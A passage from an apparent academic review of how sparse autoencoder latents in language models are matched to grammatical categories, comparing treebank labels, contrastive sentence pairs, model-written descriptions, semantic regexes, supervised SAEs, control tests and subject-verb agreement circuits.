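Auxiliaries seem to be a different kind of failure. Gemini found the right head for only 39% of auxiliary relations. In Naija (Nigerian Pidgin), SUD links each word in a chain such as *don … dey … fit … go* to the next, but Gemini flattened the chain. In some Yorùbá sentences, it made the main verb the root where SUD uses the marker *ni*. *AfriSUD* treats these as structural errors. But UD also generally uses flat attachment and lexical roots, and a language model's training data probably contains far more UD than SUD. Some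 of these errors could therefore be reasonable UD analyses. Scoring the same output against UD conversions of the treebanks would show how many.

Annotation conventions also differ between treebanks in the collection. The Swahili treebank never uses the determiner label and uses "mod" and "udep" instead, while the Yorùbá treebank never uses "udep". A parser trained on another language can therefore find the right heads in Swahili and still get a low LAS. When parsers trained on one language parsed another without further training, they found the right head for more than 70% of possessives but never the right label.

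Before scoring latents against a model's annotations, a researcher should count how often each label in the scheme occurs in them and compare the counts with those from a small hand-annotated sample. This makes it easy to spot labels that the model never assigns, which no latent can match.

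## Descriptions made without a treebank

Researchers can also describe latents without a treebank or parser by comparing sentences that have a grammatical property with near-copies that lack it, asking a language model to describe the text that activates a latent, or designing a special vocabulary for descriptions. These methods avoid annotators' mistakes, parser errors and UD's attachment rules. But someone still has to choose the properties, examples or vocabulary, and these choices are often harder to inspect than a treebank's guidelines.

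### Sentences with and without a property

*LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses 145 categories from linguistics textbooks, 99 for English and 46 for Chinese, ranging from suffixes and relative clauses to metaphor and politeness. Each category has 50 sentences that show the property, paired with minimally edited copies that lack it. For example, *My grandmother was a nurse* became *My grandmother worked as a nurse* to remove *be* as a linking verb. The researchers wrote five pairs per category by hand, used language models to produce the rest, and then edited and reviewed the results.

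They ran the sentences through Llama-3.1-8B and an SAE at each of its 32 layers. A latent counts as "on" in a sentence if its activation reaches a threshold. Let $Z^+$ be 1 if the latent is on in the original sentence and $Z^-$ be 1 if it is on in the edited copy. The ranking uses

$$PS = \Pr(Z^+=1 \mid Z^-=0), \qquad PN = \Pr(Z^-=0 \mid Z^+=1), \qquad FRC = \frac{2\,PS\,PN}{PS+PN}$$

PS is high if adding the property usually switches the latent on, and PN is high if removing it usually switches the latent off. Suppose a latent is on in 40 of the 50 originals, stays on in the copies of five of those 40, and is off in every other copy. Then PS is 35/45, or 0.78, PN is 35/40, or 0.88, and FRC is 0.82. The latents that Jing and colleagues selected for English syntax had almost the same scores on average, with a PS of 0.79, a PN of 0.87 and an FRC of 0.82.

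For each category, GPT-4o examined the ten highest-ranked latents and decided which ones matched. Three linguists agreed with its decisions on 279 of 290 latents. But the prompt named the category to look for, so GPT-4o could confirm or reject a textbook label and was unlikely to produce a different one.

The contrast between two sentences can also fit several descriptions. Changing *is eaten* to *eats* removes the passive, but also an auxiliary and a past participle. A latent for any of the three could rank highly as a "passive" latent. Some edits introduce other differences. In one published pair, *He was able to stabilize the situation* becomes *He was able to stable the situation*, which is ungrammatical despite the study's guidelines. A latent that fires on any verb after *to* could therefore be mistaken for one that detects verb-forming suffixes.

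Jing and colleagues ran useful checks against this. Their past-tense latent fired on all 80 past-tense test sentences and on none of the 320 sentences with the endings *-er*, *-ing*, *-less* and *-ness*. Past participles would have been a harder test because many, such as *chased*, look the same as the past tense.

The researchers also tested whether the latents affect the model's output. They set a latent's activation to 10 to strengthen it or to 0 to remove it, and GPT-4o judged whether the property became more or less prominent. The table compares the success rates with those for random latents from the same layer.

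| Property | Strengthened | Random latents strengthened | Removed | Random latents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12% | 4% | 48% | 44% |
| Linking verb | 52% | 24% | 48% | 40% |
| Causality | 32% | 20% | 40% | 36% |
| Simile | 72% | 52% | 48% | 52% |
| Politeness | 60% | 32% | 44% | 20% |

Strengthening the selected latents worked better than strengthening random ones in every case, but removing them had a clear effect only for politeness. With 50 trials per property, a four-point gap is about two texts. Jing and colleagues suggest that other latents compensate when one is missing. They used GPT-4o as the evaluator because they found that people could not easily see the effect of changing a single latent. GPT-4o's instructions defined linking verbs by examples such as *be*, *become* and *seem*, so a latent that promoted only *be* could have counted as a success for the whole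 category.

The theory affects the results mainly through the list of categories. The English list includes split infinitives and tag questions but has no category for prepositions, determiners or subordinating conjunctions. The method therefore could not be used to look for the adposition latents that Bondielli and colleagues studied with UD tags, or to test whether a latent responds to prepositions and conjunctions in the same way. The list also has separate entries for linking verbs and the linking verb *be*, and for past tense, irregular past tense and past time, so one latent for *was* might rank highly in several of these.

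Jing and colleagues divide the model's 32 layers into four stages, from morphology and basic syntax to deep semantics and rhetoric. They defined these stages by counting which of their own categories were most active in each layer, so a class of words without a category could not appear in any stage.

### Looking for latents that detect errors

In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) tested the narrower hypothesis that some latents fire specifically when a sentence breaks a grammatical rule. They used BLiMP's pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and SAEs for six models from the GPT-2, Gemma-3 and Qwen3.5 families.

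For each of BLiMP's 13 phenomena, they ranked latents by how much more active they were on ungrammatical sentences:

$$\Phi_j = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(z^{\text{bad}}_{i,t,j}-z^{\text{good}}_{i,t,j}\big)$$

Here $z_{i,t,j}$ is the activation of latent $j$ at token $t$ of sentence $i$, $N$ is the number of pairs and $T$ the number of tokens. They then set the highest-ranked latents to zero and measured how the probability of each sentence changed. If these latents detect errors, removing them should have three effects:

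- Ungrammatical sentences should become more probable than they do when random latents are removed.
- Grammatical sentences should hardly change.
- The effect on ungrammatical sentences should be larger than the effect on grammatical ones.

The table shows how many of the 13 phenomena met each criterion in at least one of the four layers tested, counting only results that also passed the statistical test. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

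| Model | Accuracy | Ungrammatical more probable | Grammatical stable | Larger effect on ungrammatical | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 80% | 9 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 270M | 75% | 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 74% | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 75% | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 76% | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 79% | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Only one of the 78 combinations of model and phenomenon met all three criteria in the same layer. No latents were consistently shared across all 13 phenomena. Hardy and Padó conclude that the candidates often carry information about general fluency. In GPT-2, for instance, removing the candidates for subject-verb agreement made ungrammatical sentences about 30% more probable, but also made grammatical ones about 26% more probable.

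The scores for the third criterion are less reliable. As printed, its formula compares the probabilities of the two sentences after the intervention, not how much each one changed. Agreement fails the criterion in GPT-2 even though the ungrammatical sentences gained slightly more probability than the grammatical ones. Sentences that break "island" constraints, which limit where a question word can come from, pass even though the intervention lowered their probability more than that of their grammatical partners. If we compare the changes instead, the average effect in GPT-2 is in the predicted direction for 12 of the 13 phenomena, though some differences are tiny. The instability of grammatical sentences is therefore better evidence against dedicated error detectors than these scores are.

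BLiMP's list of phenomena reflects theoretical choices. It separates subject-verb, determiner-noun and anaphor agreement but combines control and raising, which generative grammar distinguishes. A latent that responded to all agreement errors would count as shared by three phenomena on this list, but as specific to one on a list that merged them. The search for a general error detector therefore depends partly on how finely the list divides grammar. The failure to find selective effects within each phenomenon depends less on these divisions.

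### Descriptions written by a language model

A language model can describe a latent without a list of phenomena by reading passages that strongly activate it and writing what they have in common. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to 540 latents in Llama-3.2-1B, each active mainly in one of 15 languages. GPT-4.1 wrote each description from the 40 examples with the highest activation. A language model then used the descriptions to predict which sentences activate each latent, with a median accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

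Many of the descriptions read like a school grammar. One mentions "frequent use of pronouns, conjunctions, and auxiliary verbs", and another lists "numbers, dates, conjunctions, prepositions, punctuation, and proper nouns". These are roughly a treebank's categories without its guidelines. The descriptions don't specify whether *before* in *before we ate* is a conjunction, or whether *have* in *I have a dog* is an auxiliary. The model that tests a description has to classify such words itself, probably following the same textbook usage that the model that wrote it learned. The two models can thus agree on a traditional category even if the latent's boundary is different.

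The choice of examples also creates bias. The table shows how well five descriptions predicted whether a latent would fire somewhere in a sentence.

| Language in which the latent is mainly active | What the description mentions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | verb endings in Romance languages | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Japanese | Bulgarian word segments, especially in relative pronouns | 0.96 | 0.48 |
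| Thai | polite or explanatory constructions in Japanese and Korean | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Korean | King Sejong and the invention of the Hangul alphabet | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| English | conversational and narrative fragments | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The Korean latent fired in nearly every Korean text in the study, but its description covered only 2 of the 50 activating sentences in the test. Its strongest activations came from sentences about King Sejong. Andrylie and colleagues present it as a latent dedicated to historical and cultural concepts, but the low recall makes this doubtful. The English latent also fired in nearly all English texts, including news and travel writing, so "conversational" describes at most the texts where it fires strongly. Andrylie and colleagues acknowledge that relying on top examples biases the descriptions and lowers their recall.

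### How far such descriptions generalise

If a description names a concept, the latent should respond to that concept in any wording, language or script. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with Serbian, which people write in either Latin or Cyrillic letters. Software can convert one script to the other without loss, so the two versions of a sentence have the same words, grammar and meaning.

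The study used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, each with a paraphrase that native speakers had checked. For Gemma-3-27B, Karne selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it and had automatic descriptions naming a topic or meaning. The miss rate is the share of cases where such a latent failed to fire on another version of the same sentence.

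| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average miss rate for Serbian was 30.1%, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. The latents missed Serbian sentences in Cyrillic script 1.35 times as often as those in Latin script. One latent described as "Olympic athletes" fired on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about a visually impaired skier, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version. Nothing in the descriptions indicated such gaps. The Cyrillic-to-Latin miss ratios were almost the same for descriptions written by two different language models.

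The absolute rates probably exaggerate the problem. Karne chose latents that had already fired on English and Russian, which favors those languages over Serbian but doesn't favor either Serbian script. The test also used only activations at the last token of each sentence, so a latent for athletes might have fired earlier, on the word for "skier", and still counted as a miss. Karne also notes that a more general latent may fire in place of the expected one.

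The study excluded descriptions of surface form, so its results apply to grammatical descriptions only by analogy. Including the surface-form descriptions in the pool hardly changed the miss rates. A latent described as "plural nouns" on the basis of English examples could well miss many Serbian plurals. With a treebank, an analyst can calculate recall separately for each language and see where the description fails, whereas with automatic descriptions someone has to build a test like Karne's first.

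### A designed vocabulary

Prose descriptions also vary from one attempt to the next. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replaced prose with a small formal language, modelled on the regular expressions that programmers use to search text. It has three basic units, or primitives:

- A symbol matches an exact string, such as *color*.
- A lexeme matches the forms of a word, such as *color*, *colors* and *coloring*.
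- A field matches words from a category of meaning, so the field "color" matches *red* and *blue*.

Users can put pattern elements in sequence, list alternatives, make an element optional, or restrict a pattern to a context such as politics. They would describe a latent for times followed by *p.m.* as `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`.

The researchers based the vocabulary on latents rather than a theory of grammar. They examined thousands of latents by hand and added a unit whenever a recurring pattern required one, until they could describe all of them. The latents still came with top-activating examples, and the researchers decided what counted as a pattern.

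To evaluate the language, they described 100 latents per layer from SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, using GPT-4o-mini both to write the descriptions and to judge them. Semantic regexes were about as accurate as prose. When used to generate text that activates the latent, semantic regexes were statistically no more than 5% worse than prose in all three sets of latents, but the evidence on other measures varied by model. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 and 55 for two prose methods.

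The methods differed most in consistency. Semantic regexes generated for the same GPT-2 latent from different samples of text were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the two prose methods. A small vocabulary makes identical descriptions more likely whether or not they are right, much as two annotators agree more often when they start from the same parser output.

In one study, 24 AI experts wrote phrases that they expected to activate a latent and one similar phrase that they expected not to. They did at least as well with semantic regexes as with prose descriptions on 9 of 12 latents. For a latent that fires on phrases like *expected to*, the prose description also mentioned anticipating future events, which misled a participant. Semantic regexes could be too brief. One latent responded strongly to days of the week only in full sentences, but its regex led many participants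 to write a single word.

The language lets an analyst avoid some disputed boundaries when describing grammatical latents. For a latent that fires on *of*, *in* and *although*, the analyst could list three symbols without deciding whether prepositions and conjunctions form one class. But long lists are hard to read, and replacing them with a field called "preposition" would bring back the traditional category without defining it. Lexemes raise a similar problem, since someone has to decide whether the noun *coloring* is a form of the verb *color*.

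Grammatical relations are harder to express because the language has no unit for heads, subjects or clauses, and a sequence only describes neighbouring words. A latent for the subject of a sentence would probably get a description of common subjects or of the words around them. Boggust and colleagues found that descriptions grew longer and more abstract in later layers, which they interpret as growing complexity. But a latent for a simple syntactic relation could also need a long regex because the language has no unit for it.

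### When the scheme trains the dictionary

In all the studies discussed so far, researchers described latents after an SAE had learned them. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, also trained SAEs whose latents had assigned meanings from the start. They wanted to test a theory of how models store structure, so they chose sentences simple enough for the relevant concepts to seem obvious.

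Every sentence had the form *the actor will see the chef*. The subject and object each came from a list of 77 occupations, and the verb from a list of five, which gave $77^2 \times 5 = 29{,}645$ sentences. The researchers defined a concept as a word (the filler) in a syntactic position (the role), such as "actor as subject". There were 77 subject concepts, 77 object concepts and 5 verb concepts, for a total of 159.

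Their supervised SAE had exactly one latent for each concept. Training minimised

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j z_j - \alpha\sum_j \tilde{y}_j \log \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{a})_j$$

The first two terms are the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. In the third, $\mathbf{a}$ contains the latents' values before ReLU, and the softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. The target $\tilde{y}_j$ is 1/3 for the three concepts in the sentence and 0 for the rest. This term rewards the SAE for activating the three assigned latents and no others. Zhang and McCoy set $\lambda$ to 0 because the labels alone made the code sparse enough.

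They compared this with an ordinary TopK SAE and matched each of its latents to the concept it fitted best. The quality score is the probability that a latent is more active on a sentence with its concept than on one without it, so chance is 50%. The table also includes an SAE they built mathematically from separate vectors for words and positions.

| Model | TopK | Supervised | Built from word and position vectors |
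|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 72.5% | 99.99% | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 92.6% | 97.3% | 99.98% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 80.8% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.1% | 99.8% | 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 94.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

As Zhang and McCoy point out, the TopK SAEs score lower because they were trained without concept labels. A high score for the supervised SAE shows that the activations contain enough information to separate the 159 concepts. But the supervised SAE, like a probe, learned the labels from its training data, so one trained on a rival set of concepts might score just as well.

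Several rival sets of concepts also fit the sentences equally well. The subject is always the second word and the one who sees, helps or visits, so "actor as subject", "actor as second word" and "actor as agent" pick out the same sentences, and the SAE would be identical under all three names. Passive sentences would separate them. UD and SUD also give the same 159 concepts, because they agree on which word is the subject, even though they disagree on whether it attaches to *see* or *will*.

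Another experiment gives better evidence for the division into words and positions. Zhang and McCoy fitted the word and position vectors to three embedding models using sentences in which certain nouns never appeared as subjects and others never appeared as objects. The vectors still explained 95% of the variation in activations for sentences with the missing combinations, compared with 97% for sentences with combinations included in the fitting. A list of 159 unrelated concepts could not have predicted activations for the missing combinations. However, the position vectors could still encode word order rather than grammar.

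### What each method could discover

The methods differ in what the researcher has to fix in advance, and so in what they can miss.

| Method | Fixed in advance | Room for an unnamed category |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting sentences | the list of properties and how to remove each one | only if someone examines the latents that fail to match |
| Prose by a language model | the examples and the describing model's vocabulary | large, but familiar terms may hide it |
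| Semantic regexes | the primitives and the ways to combine them | patterns of words and meanings, but few grammatical relations |
| Supervised SAE | every concept, before training | almost none among the assigned latents |

The Turkish latent in Andrylie and colleagues' study is an example of an unnamed category. GPT-4.1 described it as responding to Romance verb endings, but many of its published activations in Turkish also fall on verb endings, such as *-muşlar* in *bulmuşlar* ("they apparently found"), so "verb endings in several languages" would probably be a better description. UD has no label for this category because it tags whole words, and an analyst who recorded only the first piece of each word would often miss the activations. Contrasting sentences would find the latent only if someone had thought to test endings across languages. GPT-4.1's description came closest, but it left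 out Turkish because the strongest examples were mostly Italian.

In 385 of the filler-role sentences, the subject and object are the same occupation, as in *the actor will see the actor*. An ordinary SAE could learn a latent for this repetition if that helped reconstruct the activations. The supervised SAE has no latent available for it, and its quality score would not reflect the omission.

Prose descriptions therefore offer the best chance of finding categories that are missing from every annotation scheme, provided that the examples include weak activations and several languages. Contrasting sentences are better for testing a description that already exists. For the Turkish latent, a researcher could compare verbs with and without their endings in Turkish and Italian, then add noun endings as hard negatives. The researcher would not need a treebank for this test but would still have to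 decide what counts as a verb.

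## Interventions and control tests

A latent can match a grammatical label closely for reasons that have little to do with what the model has learned about grammar. The search may have been wide enough to find a match for almost any list of words, the words' meanings may be enough to predict the label, or the pattern may already exist in the text before any training. Controls exist for all three problems, but they help little when the label puts a boundary in the wrong place. Interventions help in that case only if researchers design them to test that boundary.

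### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the random-label control used in the GUM study described above. They gave each word form in the Penn Treebank a fixed random tag, drawn from the treebank's 45 tags at their usual frequencies. In a similar control for syntactic heads, they gave each word form a fixed rule that attached it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Selectivity is the accuracy on real labels minus the accuracy on random ones. The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo.

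| Labels | Probe | Real | Random | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tags | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Heads | bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Heads | one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and by more than 21 points on random tags. The random-tag control can also change a conclusion about layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but their selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real and random tags, was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first.

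Selectivity is a less reliable check on whether a representation "genuinely encodes" a property than *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, suggests. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues that random labels remove all ambiguity by giving each word only one tag, so the best possible model for the control task just memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. In the GUM study by Bondielli and colleagues, a large gap between real and random labels did not show that the latents responded to context.

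Single latents need a different control, because an analyst searches for them instead of training them on labels. The analyst could assign the labels to word forms at random, repeat the search, and record how well the best latent matches each random category. This would be most revealing for tags that cover few word forms, such as Penn's TO, which covers only *to*. If the random version of TO contained only *with*, and the dictionary had a latent for *with*, the random category would also get a near-perfect match. The good score for the real TO would then be evidence of a latent for the word *to* rather than for a grammatical category.

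### Nonsense words

A probe can use the meaning of a real sentence to predict its structure. In *the dog chased the cat*, for example, it can use the fact that dogs chase things. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed this cue by replacing words in the test sentences of the English Web Treebank with pronounceable nonsense words, leaving the syntax trees unchanged. They drew on 1,361 nonsense words, inflected by rule, and substituted them only where the grammatical features matched. They named the result after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky".

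Two kinds of probe were trained on ordinary sentences, using BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and then tested on both versions. With one kind, the share of links recovered, ignoring direction, fell by 15.4 points on average, though BERT still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points. With the other, the structural probe, BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words fell by 53% and RoBERTa's by 77%. GPT-2 did slightly worse than a rule that links each word to its neighbour.

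Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack syntax, because the probes were trained only on ordinary text and may have failed for that reason. Tokenizers probably also split the nonsense words into unusual pieces. SAE latents can be read without a trained probe, so the test could have fewer confounds for them. If a noun latent stops firing on *plonts* in *the plonts slept*, it probably responds to familiar nouns rather than to the position after *the*.

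### Random models and random dictionaries

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether latents look interpretable even when the model has learned nothing. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge which marked tokens in new passages had activated each latent.

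The description scores for trained and random models were often similar, especially for the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers fed the model fresh noise for every token, so that a word no longer had a consistent vector. But most latents in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens, whereas those in the trained models covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues claim that average description scores can't establish that SAEs find something in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing there.

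The risk of mistaking a latent for a single word for one that represents a grammatical category is greatest in closed classes. Even a randomised model has a distinct vector for *and*, so an SAE could learn a latent for *and* that would score well as a detector of coordinating conjunctions. Analysts can detect this by scoring the latents of a randomised model against the same treebank, much as Kuznetsov did with a randomised BERT for semantic roles.

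Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. They fixed the latents' directions at random values, kept them close to those values, or fixed the encoder weights that determine when each latent fires. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on automatic descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits. The comparison is slightly weaker evidence against trained SAEs than it looks, because a direction "close to random" could have a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with its starting point, which leaves up to 36% of its squared length for training to determine.

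The same researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. In their more realistic setting, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions while explaining about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the recovered directions were frequent. If an SAE has no latent for a rare construction, that is therefore weak evidence that the model has no such category.

### Why these controls miss a misplaced boundary

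Each control changes one part of the experiment and leaves the categories alone.

| Control | What changes | What it can reveal | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | which words have which label | a probe or search that would fit any list of words | the set of labels |
| Nonsense words | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | reliance on familiar words and their meanings | the trees and the function words |
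| Random model | the model's weights | a match that requires no learning by the model | the labels |
| Partly random SAE | the dictionary | a score that requires little learning by the SAE | the labels |

Suppose a treebank merged nouns and adverbs, which linguists treat as separate categories, into a single tag. Nouns have similar activations to one another, and so do adverbs, so a probe would learn the merged tag far more easily than random labels. It would also do better on a trained model than on a randomly initialized one, so the tag would pass both controls.

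The same applies to more plausible boundaries. The hypothetical latent from the earlier section, which fires on both prepositions and subordinating conjunctions, would beat the random baselines whether it was labeled ADP or IN. Nonsense words would not help distinguish the two labels either, because the substitution leaves *from* and *although* in place.

### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

Interventions can test whether the model relies on a latent, which labels cannot do. English agreement is a good test case because the outcome is whether the model produces *is* or *are*, which can be scored without a treebank.

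In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used pairs of sentence openings that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as *the teacher* and *the teachers*. They covered four structures: a subject alone, a subject inside a relative clause, a main subject followed by a relative clause, and a main subject followed by a prepositional phrase. For each SAE latent in Pythia-70M, they estimated how much the model's preference for one verb form would change if the latent took its value from the other opening. The latents with the largest effects form a circuit, together with the parts of the activations that the SAEs failed to reconstruct.

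They tested a circuit $C$ by replacing everything outside it with average values. If $m$ is the model's average preference for one verb form over the other,

$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\emptyset$ is the model with everything averaged. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Averaging out just a few nodes of the circuit was enough to destroy the model's performance. Removing the reconstruction errors in the model's main information stream also disrupted it severely, so the latents did not do all the work.

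For agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues inspected a smaller circuit of 86 nodes by hand. Some latents detect the subject's number and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of a phrase that modifies the subject and help carry the number to the end of that phrase. The circuit has a faithfulness of 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

The circuit for prepositional phrases overlaps heavily with the one for relative clauses, which suggests that the model uses something like the category "word that begins a modifier of the subject". Neither UD nor Penn has a tag for this category. *Near* in *the secretaries near the cars* is ADP in UD and IN in Penn, while *that* in *the athlete that the managers like* is a pronoun in UD and a *wh*-determiner in Penn. A latent for the category would therefore score badly under both tagsets.

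Later work confirms the general picture with other methods. *RelP* (2025) searched for agreement circuits in the same SAEs but estimated effects differently. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) used no SAEs and found that 18 neurons and one attention head, a component that moves information between words, carry most of the agreement signal in Pythia-1b. The circuit also worked on natural sentences from Wikipedia. It kept changing long after the model learned agreement. Early in training, the circuit used two other heads and many more neurons, but accuracy was already 99.0%, compared with 94.8% at the end. Two models with the same grammatical behaviour can therefore differ internally, and a description of one latent may not apply to an earlier version of the same model.

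### Grammatical number in three models

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, published the most detailed study so far in November. They worked mainly on Pythia-70M, reused three of Marks and colleagues' sentence sets, and added 200 pairs with longer relative clauses. Instead of one verb pair, their outcome combines 367 pairs such as *says* and *say*. Its core is the logarithm of the singular form's probability divided by the plural form's, and likely verbs count for more. (A tagger influenced even this measure. The researchers used spaCy to exclude forms such as *houses* that are often nouns.)

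To measure a latent's effect, they gave it the value it has in the other sentence of the pair. If $B$ is the preference for singular verbs, the strength of turning a plural sentence singular is

$$\text{strength}=\frac{B_{\text{plural, edited}}-B_{\text{plural}}}{B_{\text{singular}}-B_{\text{plural}}}$$

With $B=-2$ for the plural sentence and $B=2$ for the singular one, a strength of 0.56 means that the edit raised $B$ to 0.24. The table gives results for the strongest grammatical-number latent in the word embeddings of each of three models. In each cell, the first figure is for making a plural subject singular and the second is for the reverse.

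| Model | Main subject, then relative clause | Main subject, then prepositional phrase | Subject inside relative clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

Almost all the number latents that Solinsky and Pakhomov found on nouns are more active on plurals. Of the 15 different embedding latents that passed their threshold across the three models, only one was more active on singulars. They conclude that the models mark plural and treat singular as the default, which linguists call a privative arrangement. UD instead gives nouns parallel singular and plural values, and Penn has a separate tag for each. An analyst who searched for a "singular noun" latent because the tagset has that label might find nothing, although the model handles singular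 nouns well.

The evidence for a default singular is not conclusive. In Llama, adding the plural latent generally had a larger effect than removing it. SAEs may also favour this result, because a code is sparser if a latent fires on the rarer of two values, and plural nouns are less common than singular ones in most English text. The model could represent the contrast symmetrically even if the SAE has a latent for only one side. Applying the same method to a contrast whose marked member is more frequent would help to separate the two explanations.

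### What an effect on agreement leaves open

These experiments are good evidence that the models use grammatical number. When researchers remove plural information from the subject, the models shift towards singular verbs. But annotation schemes can group words in different ways, and several of these groupings are consistent with the same effects.

The plural latents in Pythia respond to words with different kinds of meaning. One responds most strongly to people and groups (*women*, *workers*), another mainly to objects (*lamps*, *trucks*) and a third to words from art, learning and religion (*poems*, *saints*). All three affect verb agreement. The results are compatible with a single category of plural nouns that the SAE has split, or with several categories that have the same effect on agreement. These latents come from embeddings, which are identical in every context, so they can track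 plural word forms but not the difference between one *sheep* and several, which both UD and Penn annotate.

The Penn tag VBP covers every present-tense verb form except the third person singular, so *have* has the same tag in *I have*, *you have* and *they have*. The features that Hall Maudslay and Cotterell list for their UD treebank mark number on *walks* but not on *walk*. A latent that promotes *are*, *have* and *do* could therefore be a plural latent or a VBP latent. The test sentences can't separate these descriptions, because all their subjects are nouns. The words it promotes also include French *sont*, Portuguese *são* and Italian *hanno*, which favours the plural description because all three are third person plural forms. Sentences that begin with *I* would be a better test, because a VBP latent should fire after *I* and a plural latent should not.

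Evidence from agreement does not favor UD or SUD either. In *the dogs have chased the cat*, the subject agrees with *have*, which is its head in SUD, while UD connects the two words through *chased*. A left-to-right model predicts *have* before it has processed *chased*. A causal path from *dogs* to *have* would therefore exist whichever tree was right, so finding one does not support SUD over UD.

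### Edits that work through unused routes

An edit can change the output without revealing how the model normally produces it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues (2024), and a version with two numbers shows how it works. Let the first number be −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, but suppose that nothing later in the model uses it. Let the second number control the verb, but suppose that it is always 0 on real text. A researcher copies information from a plural sentence into a singular one along the direction $\mathbf{v}=(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

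$$(-1,0)+\Big[\big((1,0)-(-1,0)\big)\cdot\mathbf{v}\Big]\mathbf{v}=(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1)$$

The second number is now 1, so the model chooses a plural verb. The model never uses this pathway when processing ordinary sentences, even though the researcher appears to have found its direction for grammatical number.

Solinsky and Pakhomov found a related problem with latent 961 in one of their SAEs. Activating it at the end of a relative clause strongly promoted plural verbs. In normal operation, however, its activation followed the noun inside the clause rather than the main subject, so the model was not using it for the agreement they were studying. They therefore required candidates to have clearly different activations in singular and plural sentences before any edit. They measured this difference with Cliff's delta, the probability that a random plural value exceeds a random singular one minus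 the probability of the reverse, and discarded latents with values between −0.7 and 0.7.

Failed edits are ambiguous too, since a model may have a second route that takes over when the first is blocked. Other checks concern the edit itself. Replacing an activation with the SAE's reconstruction also removes whatever the SAE failed to capture, so Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change:

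$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+D(\mathbf{z}'-\mathbf{z})$$

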